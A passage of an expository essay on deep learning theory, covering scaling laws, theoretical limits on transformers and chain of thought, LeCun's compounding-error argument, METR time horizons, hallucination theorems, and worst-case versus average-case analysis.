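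Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponents in four fields, using computing time equivalent to about 50 years on a single graphics processor. They enlarged the networks as they added data. The last column below shows the calculated increase in data that would halve the error if each curve continued unchanged.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
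|---|---|---|
| Classical theory | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Theorists correctly predicted a power law, but their predictions of its exponent were far off, most of all for language. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but barely changed the exponent. Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponent depends on the data, and concluded that engineers would have to measure it.

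### Two recipes for spending compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss follows power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They used the fitted curves to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, and recommended very large models trained on relatively little data. By their estimate, training with ten times as much computation required a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data.

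Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better than Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

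Both groups had fitted smooth curves to careful measurements. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three problems in the experiments by Kaplan's group, which had left out the last layer's computation, used a warmup that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. When they corrected these problems, they got the 2022 recipe. An empirical law can therefore fit its data well and still lead to poor choices if the small models in the fit perform worse than they could.

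The best-known success is a forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training computation, b is negative and c is a floor that no amount of computation removes. They used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without any of its partial results, and it closely matched the final loss on a body of computer code that they had kept out of training. OpenAI published the forecast only together with the outcome, so outsiders have to take its timing on trust. It was also an extrapolation from measurements, with no theorem behind it.

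### Where the exponents come from

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws and the edge of stability with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as simple regularities that researchers found by measurement. Newton explained Kepler's laws most of a century after Kepler found them. Theorists have proposed several explanations for scaling laws.

One idea relies on the geometry of the data. If the examples fill a space of d dimensions, halving the spacing between them takes 2ᵈ times as many. With m examples, the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbour shrinks only as m^(−1/d), so the error falls slowly when d is large. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed a theory of this kind, in which the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data. The theory explains why exponents are small, but calculating one requires an estimate of the dimension of language or of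 photographs.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed another idea in 2023, based on the fact that a few words, facts and skills are common and many are rare. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a model learns the n most common ones. The total frequency of the skills it lacks is then proportional to n^−a, which is a power law. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out a related case exactly, for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. They derived the loss from the model's width, the vocabulary size and the distribution of word frequencies, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

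However, scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs whose correlations contain no power law, and the loss still followed scaling laws. In 2025, Yizhou Liu and colleagues found another possible source of scaling laws in how networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

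The most specific theory for real language models is in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It uses two measurable properties of text:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β.
- Predictions improve with longer context. With only the last n tokens to go on, the best possible loss exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^−γ.

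In a training set of P tokens, sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so the model can use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the loss formula gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)), so the predicted exponent is γ/(2β). For a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.325. If β were 1, a hundred times as much text would let the model use context ten times as long, which would roughly halve the excess loss.

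Cagnetta and colleagues compared this exponent with the learning curves of two kinds of transformer, on the stories and on Wikipedia articles, and found a very good match. The formula has no constants they could adjust to fit those curves. It applies when data, rather than model size or computation, limits performance. It also assumes the model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable context, which they don't expect kernel methods or shallow networks to do.

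They say no earlier theory could predict the exponent of any modern language model trained on natural text. Their own result isn't quite an advance prediction either. Nobody can count every possible long context, so they estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained. The estimates agreed across architectures, so one well-trained model might be enough to forecast the exponent for a new collection of text. Nobody has made such a forecast yet, so in every case so far, measurement has come before prediction.

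### What the loss leaves out

Forecasting a model's loss is different from forecasting what it will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) stresses that a model's overall performance improves smoothly with scale, while specific behaviours may appear unpredictably. OpenAI likewise reported that it could predict only some aspects of GPT-4's performance.

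The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.0005. On long tasks, gradual improvement in the accuracy of each step can also produce a sudden jump in the success rate. If a task takes 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent, it succeeds 61 percent of the time.

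In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that performance rises steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. They concluded that no simple family of curves fits all these patterns, and trained a neural network to extrapolate them instead. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by 1.99 percent on average, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve fitted to the loss. The network predicts from a model's earlier scores on the same task, so it helps little in forecasting when an ability will first appear.

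## Theoretical limits claimed for language models, 2020 to 2026

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss but not its abilities. Researchers also argued that models' abilities had limits that no amount of scaling could overcome. These arguments concerned how much a network can compute in a fixed number of layers, how errors build up in long answers, and whether a model can avoid making up facts.

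### Parity and brackets

A transformer processes all its input tokens at once. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with more weight on those that score as relevant. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input gets no extra rounds of calculation, whereas an LSTM takes one step per token.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that self-attention limits transformers' ability to compute parity and to check whether two types of brackets match. The first proof covers hard attention, where each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the input bits, say a tenth, so that they draw the network's attention. The output then depends on a limited number of the other bits, and that limit doesn't grow with the input.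 In a long enough input, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output, so flipping it changes the parity but not the network's answer.

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Changing one of n tokens then changes the final result by at most a constant divided by n, even though it reverses the right answer. The probabilities the network gives the two answers therefore get closer together as the input gets longer. On 1,000 bits, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.501. It would be right every time, but its loss would be 0.997 bits, compared with 1 bit for tossing a coin.

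Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. They brought its loss close to zero with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a layer's numbers and can magnify small differences. Hahn's limit for soft attention therefore applied to confidence rather than accuracy, and layer normalization could remove it.

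Hahn noted that the theorems need not limit real systems, because for any maximum length, some transformer handles every shorter input perfectly. Hahn also suggested that language may not require unlimited nesting, since people struggle with deeply nested sentences too.

### Constant-depth circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a broader limit. If the numbers inside a transformer have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, then a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute everything the transformer computes. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. It includes parity, which a network of threshold units can compute with one hidden layer.

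Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size, or decide for every grammar whether it generates a given sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Because parallel computation makes very large training runs possible, they saw a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm".

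The paper states that its limits apply only to sufficiently large inputs, and that its proof doesn't cover a model that uses its own earlier output as input. Language models do this whenever they write more than one token.

### Writing the steps down

Suppose a prompt describes n rearrangements of five cups and asks for their final order. If a standard conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer immediately for every n. But a model that writes down the order after each rearrangement only has to apply one at a time. The text serves as its memory, and each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version of this problem as an example of what written steps, known as a chain of thought, make possible.

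Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. The last row of the table comes from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Written steps for an input of length n | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with logarithmic memory |
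| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

In the proofs, a slightly modified transformer simulates a conventional computer, using the tokens it writes to record each step. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The computation can also take many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links takes on the order of n² steps for an input of n tokens, or about a million steps for 1,000 tokens.

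Theorists had proved part of this result before anyone used it. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that a transformer can carry out any computation if it may produce as many outputs as it needs and store numbers with unlimited precision. They presented this as a fact about an idealized machine, not as a way to get better answers.

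In July 2020, users experimenting with GPT-3 discovered that it failed most simple multiplication problems but could often solve them in a fictional dialogue where a character worked step by step. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, then trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". After models of various sizes were trained to add numbers with up to eight digits, they were tested on numbers with nine or ten. Those without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size. In a model trained to evaluate polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8 to 50.7 percent. But with only 374 training tasks, a model that traced real Python programs line by line got 5 percent right, against 10 percent for one that answered directly.

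Nye and colleagues' theoretical reason for the scratchpad was that a model with a fixed number of layers has the same computing time for easy and hard problems. But they doubted that formal bounds mattered much in practice, because a large model might memorize the answers for all inputs up to a certain size. The first theorems about chains of thought, such as those in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), came about a year and a half later.

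Theory anticipated that extra steps could help, experiments then showed that they did, and the precise theorems followed. The limits on what a model can do when it answers immediately still hold, and Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this type. The suggested weakness of scaling was much less serious than it looked, because engineers could keep the parallel architecture and let the model write more before answering.

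### LeCun's compounding errors

Long answers raise a different worry. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and base each on those before it. In slides for a seminar at New York University, LeCun wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and could not be made factual (PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces LeCun's posts explaining why. If e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

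(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is fully correct 0.004 percent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to about 0.7 percent. LeCun accepted that training could reduce this error rate, but thought a full solution required non-autoregressive models.

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, whatever came before it, and that no error can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet these conditions. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

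The result changes if the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token but, once wrong, has a 10 percent chance per token of correcting itself. The probability that it is on track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, however long the answer is. An outside check also helps. If only 1 attempt in 100 succeeds but a program can identify a success, 500 independent attempts produce at least one success 99 percent of the time.

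Some who accepted LeCun's argument thought that models could learn to recover from their own mistakes only by training on a vast collection of those mistakes with human corrections, and that nobody would ever assemble one. Reinforcement learning made such a collection unnecessary for many tasks, because the model generates its own attempts and a program rewards those that reach a correct result.

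Errors are also not independent, and one error can make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long, simple tasks after giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step fell as the tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text. Making models larger did not fix this on its own, but having them reason before each answer greatly reduced it. The paper also draws an optimistic conclusion from arithmetic like LeCun's. If accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error rises from 69 to 693.

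### Hours of work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-3's horizon was about 9 seconds and GPT-4's about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative.

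If a 12-hour task takes an agent 100,000 tokens, succeeding half the time would require fewer than 7 fatal errors per million tokens. Either errors have become extremely rare or agents repair most of them. LeCun's formula is compatible with the first possibility, but it can't be used to predict failure at a given length without also predicting the error rate, e.

METR's figures also provide a rough test of how the formula relates success to task length. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes, and half the time on tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes. If the chance of a fatal error were constant per minute of work, as the formula assumes, a model with the first result would succeed half the time on tasks of about 3 hours 15 minutes. Success therefore declines much more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Agents repairing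 their errors could explain this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the tests contained few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

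METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. This weakness concerns the kind of task rather than its length, so it doesn't follow from the compounding of errors.

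### Mathematical proofs

Long proofs should be among the hardest tasks for an error-prone model, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle.

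On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until the model moved ahead of him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Language models can therefore do real mathematics, including solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

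If each of those lines had carried an independent risk of an uncorrectable error, that risk would have had to be below about 1 in 25 million for the proof to have an even chance of being correct. But Lean rejects false steps, and the model can then replace them. It could be argued that LeCun's formula doesn't describe a model with a proof checker. The formula could then still hold, but the forecast that autoregressive models were doomed would not, because these systems still write one token at a time.

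LeCun remains sceptical of language models. In April he described the industry's bet on their reaching human-level intelligence as "complete BS" and called for systems that learn from video, audio and other kinds of data (Brown University, 2026). His argument is separate from the proofs, which don't settle it.

### Why calibrated models make things up

A proof checker can't supply a model with facts such as a person's birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that models that meet a calibration condition must state false facts at a predictable rate, even if their training data contain no errors. Unlike Gold's theorem, the result doesn't need an adversary to choose the examples.

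The theorem covers models that are calibrated, which roughly means that statements appear in their output as often as in truthful text. Suppose the text consists of people's birthdays, and half of all new statements are about people who don't appear in the training data. A model that only repeated birthdays from training would produce each one twice as often as it appears in real text, so it wouldn't be calibrated. About half of a calibrated model's statements must give birthdays that weren't in the training data. The model has no information about which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of those statements are false.

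The general result is that a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the missing mass, the probability that a new true statement is absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala estimate the missing mass from the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. The proof assumes that true statements are rare among the plausible unseen ones, and that the training data give no reason to favour some plausible unseen statements over others. These assumptions suit facts such as birthdays, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new sums. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless a further assumption holds.

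*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the argument to models that answer prompts, including those that reason or search for information. The argument doesn't require the model to be a transformer or to predict the next word. In one example, the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

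### The option of not answering

A model can always avoid a false answer by saying that it doesn't know, so these theorems don't show that hallucination is unavoidable, as many people thought they did. Answering this way makes the model imitate its training text less closely, so the 2023 theorem no longer applies to it.

The 2025 paper argues that common tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the test deducts one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75 percent.

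The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test, AA-Omniscience, that penalizes wrong answers. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it can't give the right one. In late October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

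If two models each knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, a rate of 59 percent would mean about 24 false answers, and a rate of 4 percent would mean fewer than two. These figures aren't comparable with the missing mass, which concerns freely generated statements. But they refute the forecast that capable models must often make things up, because Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's overall ranking when its rate was 11 percent.

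A low hallucination rate doesn't imply much knowledge, however. In another of Artificial Analysis's rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 67 percent of the questions correctly. If a model hasn't learned a fact and nothing else implies it, the model has to look it up, guess or decline to answer.

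## Worst-case and uniform assumptions across the record

In many of the failed forecasts, people took a theorem about the hardest possible case, or about all cases weighted equally, as a description of the cases they would meet in practice. The table compares sixteen forecasts by the cases that the underlying theory covers.

| Theory | Cases it covers | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold's theorem, 1967 | For every learner, some language and order of examples | No general-purpose learner can pick up grammar from examples | Wrong |
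| Perceptrons, 1969 | For every limited perceptron, some picture | Adding layers will lead nowhere | Wrong |
| Training three units, 1988 | Some training sets | Training networks is intrinsically hard | Wrong for large networks |
| Adam's counterexamples, 2018 | For every choice of settings, some convex problem | Adam needs replacing | Wrong |
| Fixed-depth transformers, 2022 | For every transformer, some long inputs | Scaling has a built-in weakness | Right for immediate answers, but models can write out steps |
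| VC bounds | All sources of data and all functions in the class | Networks with more weights than examples will overfit | Wrong |
| Classical learning curves | All sources of data | Four times the data halves the error | It took 9 to 39,000 times the data |
| Step-size limit | All losses with low enough curvature | Training stays below the limit | Wrong, though the limit is real |
| Vanishing gradients, 1991 | All networks with small enough weights | Learning over long delays fails unless the factor per step is about 1 | Right |
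| Size of the weights, 1998 | All sources of data | Counting weights is a poor guide to overfitting | Right |
| No free lunch, 1996 | Average over all functions, equally weighted | Each field needs its own method | Wrong |
| Parity, 1993 | Average over all parities, equally weighted | Gradient descent fails on large parities | Right |
| Starting weights, 2010 to 2018 | Average over random starting weights | Which deep networks can begin to learn | Right |
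| Tangent kernel, 2018 | Average over random starting weights, infinite width | The accuracy of trained networks | Too low on photographs |
| muP, 2020 | Average over random starting weights, infinite width | The best learning rate stays the same as width grows | Mostly right |
| Compounding errors | Average over independent, equally likely errors | Language models will fail at long answers | Wrong |

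Five of the eight outright failures involved worst-case or uniform assumptions. Gold's theorem, the hardness result for training three-unit networks and the counterexamples to Adam each show that a bad case exists, and people inferred that ordinary cases would be bad too. The VC bound allows for the worst source of data, and people treated this upper limit as an estimate. The no-free-lunch theorems average uniformly over all possible functions, nearly all of which are noise.

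But some worst-case results predicted real failures. Hochreiter proved that gradients shrink in every network whose weights are small enough, so the result covered ordinary networks of that kind along with the strange ones. A proof that some networks fail would not have supported the same forecast. A uniform average can also be the right one. The parity result averages over all the subsets of positions that could determine the label, and an experimenter really can draw such a subset at random. Nobody draws photographs or languages that way. (Some arguments about the goals of future AI also weight all possibilities equally.)

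The other three outright failures have different causes. Minsky and Papert offered their conjecture about extra layers as an intuition. The forecast about step sizes was based on modelling the loss as a parabola, and the argument about compounding errors assumed that every token had the same independent chance of being wrong. Both assumptions simplify ordinary behaviour and were chosen partly because they make calculation easier. The tangent kernel averages over starting weights that engineers use, but it was still misleading because it assumes that hidden units barely change. An average-case theory can therefore fail as badly as a worst-case one if its convenient assumptions are false where it matters.

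### The simplex method as a precedent

Theorists had already seen a gap between worst-case bounds and practice in the simplex method, which is fast in practice although Klee and Minty proved that it can take exponential time. In the 1970s and 1980s, Borgwardt, Smale and others proved that it takes polynomial time on average over various kinds of random linear programs, but real linear programs do not resemble random ones. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) quote Alan Edelman's warning against thinking of a random matrix as a typical one.

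Spielman and Teng combined worst-case and average-case analysis. In their smoothed analysis, an adversary picks any input, and random noise then changes its numbers slightly. The smoothed running time is the expected time for the worst input the adversary could pick. This is the same as worst-case analysis when there is no noise, and average-case analysis when the noise overwhelms the input.

Suppose an algorithm takes 1,000 steps on most inputs and a million on a few bad ones. If the noise leaves a bad input bad only once in a million times, the smoothed time is about 1,001 steps. If the bad inputs fill a region much wider than the noise, the smoothed time stays at about a million, even if the region is a small enough share of all inputs that the average time is low.

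Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Their bound grows as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables, n constraints and noise of standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, that is 10⁴²⁸ steps for a linear program with 100 variables and 1,000 constraints when σ = 0.01. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced the bound to about 10⁸ steps for the same program and proved that no simplex method's running time can depend much less on the noise. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program, so even this bound is far too high.

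Smoothed analysis may also model the wrong inputs. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries in most real linear programs are nonzero, whereas the noise makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero entries, Klee and Minty's example still takes exponential time under one standard rule for choosing moves. The theory also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, but software manuals tell users to enter their numbers as precisely as possible. In one real program, random changes of 0.1 percent to the entries of a single constraint made the old solution violate it by 150 percent on average, evidently because the entries were related in ways that independent noise destroys.

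Bach and colleagues propose choosing the assumptions before looking for a proof. They studied source code and manuals and interviewed developers, then proved a polynomial bound for a simplex method with features that real implementations share, such as a tolerance for tiny constraint violations. This explanation is better grounded, but it came more than 75 years after the simplex method was introduced.

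### Other explanations for the failures

A common alternative explanation for the theory's failures is that theorists left out the data and the training algorithm. The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* makes this criticism of uniform convergence bounds, which must account for bad functions even if training is extremely unlikely to find them.

The objection that theory assumes too little about the data overlaps with the objection to worst-case analysis, because a theorist who assumes nothing has to allow for the worst possible data. Roughgarden calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it rather paranoid outside security applications, where an opponent may actually choose the inputs.

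Roughgarden uses the example of a cache, a computer's small, fast memory, to show what a description of the data can add to worst-case analysis. When the cache is full, the computer has to remove one page of data to make room for another. If the cache holds three pages and a program uses four, an adversary can always request the missing page, so every deterministic rule for removing pages fails every time, and worst-case analysis rates them all equally bad. In practice, removing the least recently used page usually works best, because programs tend to return to pages they used recently. In 2005 Albers and colleagues measured this tendency by the most distinct pages requested in any n consecutive requests. They proved that if this number grows slowly with n, the least-recently-used rule rarely fails.

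A theory can account for both the data and the algorithm and still predict poorly. The tangent kernel depends on both, but Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how many examples a network needs. The spectral-norm bounds of 2017 used the trained weights and still predicted the effect of depth in the wrong direction. Roughgarden warns of a separate risk, that designing an algorithm for one assumed distribution can overfit it to that assumption.

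Readers also went beyond what the theorems proved. Gold and Hahn were both more cautious than many people who cited them, but Blum and Rivest drew their own pessimistic conclusion, and Freund and Schapire read their own bound as a forecast. Almost any failed forecast can be explained this way, because a correct theorem can't imply a false forecast about a case that meets its assumptions. Successful forecasts went beyond the theorems too. Yang and colleagues relied on hyperparameter transfer years before anyone proved even a simple case of it. Someone who refused to go beyond the theorems would have avoided the bad forecasts but also missed this good one.

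Hinton's explanation for what happened in the 1990s was that computers were too slow and labelled datasets too small. Small tests did mislead some people. Geman and colleagues doubted that general-purpose networks could learn hard perceptual tasks after experiments with at most 24 hidden units. But Rumelhart and colleagues correctly guessed from tiny networks that extra connections would provide ways around poor minima, and the inventors of LSTM tested it only on artificial tasks. Small scale better explains why wrong forecasts lasted so long than why people made them.

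### Forgotten successes

Five of the sixteen forecasts were clear successes, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often theory is right, because people remember spectacular failures and take reliable theorems for granted. For example, engineers rely on a worst-case guarantee whenever they measure a network's error on held-out examples, but few people count this as a success of theory. Roughgarden notes that worst-case analysis also accurately predicts the running times of many algorithms taught to undergraduates.

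Dull failures are also missing from the record, because there is usually no story to tell about a theorist's wrong forecast that nobody acted on.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want theorists to predict typical, measurable behaviour. They expect a science that describes averages over many weights and examples, which they call "learning mechanics" after the branches of physics. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. In worst-case analysis, by contrast, one handcrafted exception refutes a general claim.

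They see evidence for such a science in models that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical regularities such as scaling laws, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour that different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

One solvable model is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Suppose the correct product is s, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and both weights start at the same small positive value. With very small training steps, the product a = w₁w₂ changes at the rate 2a(s − a). It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, then levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half of s after 3.5 units of time when s is 1, but after 23 when s is 0.1. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, under suitable starting conditions,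 many separate equations of this kind describe the training of a larger linear network. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

Simon and colleagues also describe a widespread belief that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, so that finite size saves money but generally harms performance. They say they would be wrong on this point if finite size had a general benefit that engineers couldn't get in any other way.

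### Chan's objection and partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan found the paper more convincing on whether there will be some theory than on whether that theory will be broad or useful. Chan wrote that the research had mostly explained known effects, and that its one notable application, muP, can be derived from a simple toy model. Working out which algorithm a particular network has learned is not part of learning mechanics, and Chan considers that a far more ambitious goal. In a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan said that the field had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting".

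Another commenter there compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when nobody could fully explain the Sun but the partial theories were on the right track. Chan replied that by about 1930 physicists knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from. Chan thinks deep learning theory has only a rudimentary equivalent of that knowledge.

Chan partly retracted the review a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of muP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but now sees it as part of a research tradition that makes cumulative progress. Chan recommends that tradition to mathematically minded students, but still thinks a theory of why trained networks generalize, or which features they learn, is far from established.

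Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics also needs a theory of data. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works in the field and likes the proposal, says no satisfying theory of data exists yet.

### Singular learning theory

Chan was kinder to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and favours settings that explain the data well. How strongly it favours a whole region of settings depends on the region's free energy F, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, averaged over the region. Lower is better. For a large number of examples n,

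F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard rises. If the settings within t of the best loss have a volume proportional to t^λ, and n examples can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, then the volume of acceptable settings is about n^−λ. The negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

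In classical statistics, the best setting lies at the bottom of a bowl, and λ is half the number of weights. For two weights between −1 and 1 and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the loss is below 0.01 for 0.8 percent of settings and below 0.0001 for 0.008 percent. The two-weight network has a different shape. If its right output is 0, its loss is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The loss is below 0.01 for 33 percent of settings and below 0.0001 for 5.6 percent. Here λ is ½ instead of 1. (The full formula, as in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), also subtracts a much smaller term in cases like this, where lines of perfect settings cross.)

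Murfet, Wei and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that λ is the right way to count a network's effective parameters. A standard statistical criterion uses half the number of weights in place of λ, and by that criterion one should almost never choose a deep network. For a Bayesian learner, the average error on new data, suitably measured, is about λ/n, so a huge network can generalize well if its λ is small. The standard results assume that some setting of the weights matches the true pattern exactly. Exact Bayesian prediction also requires too much computation for real networks.

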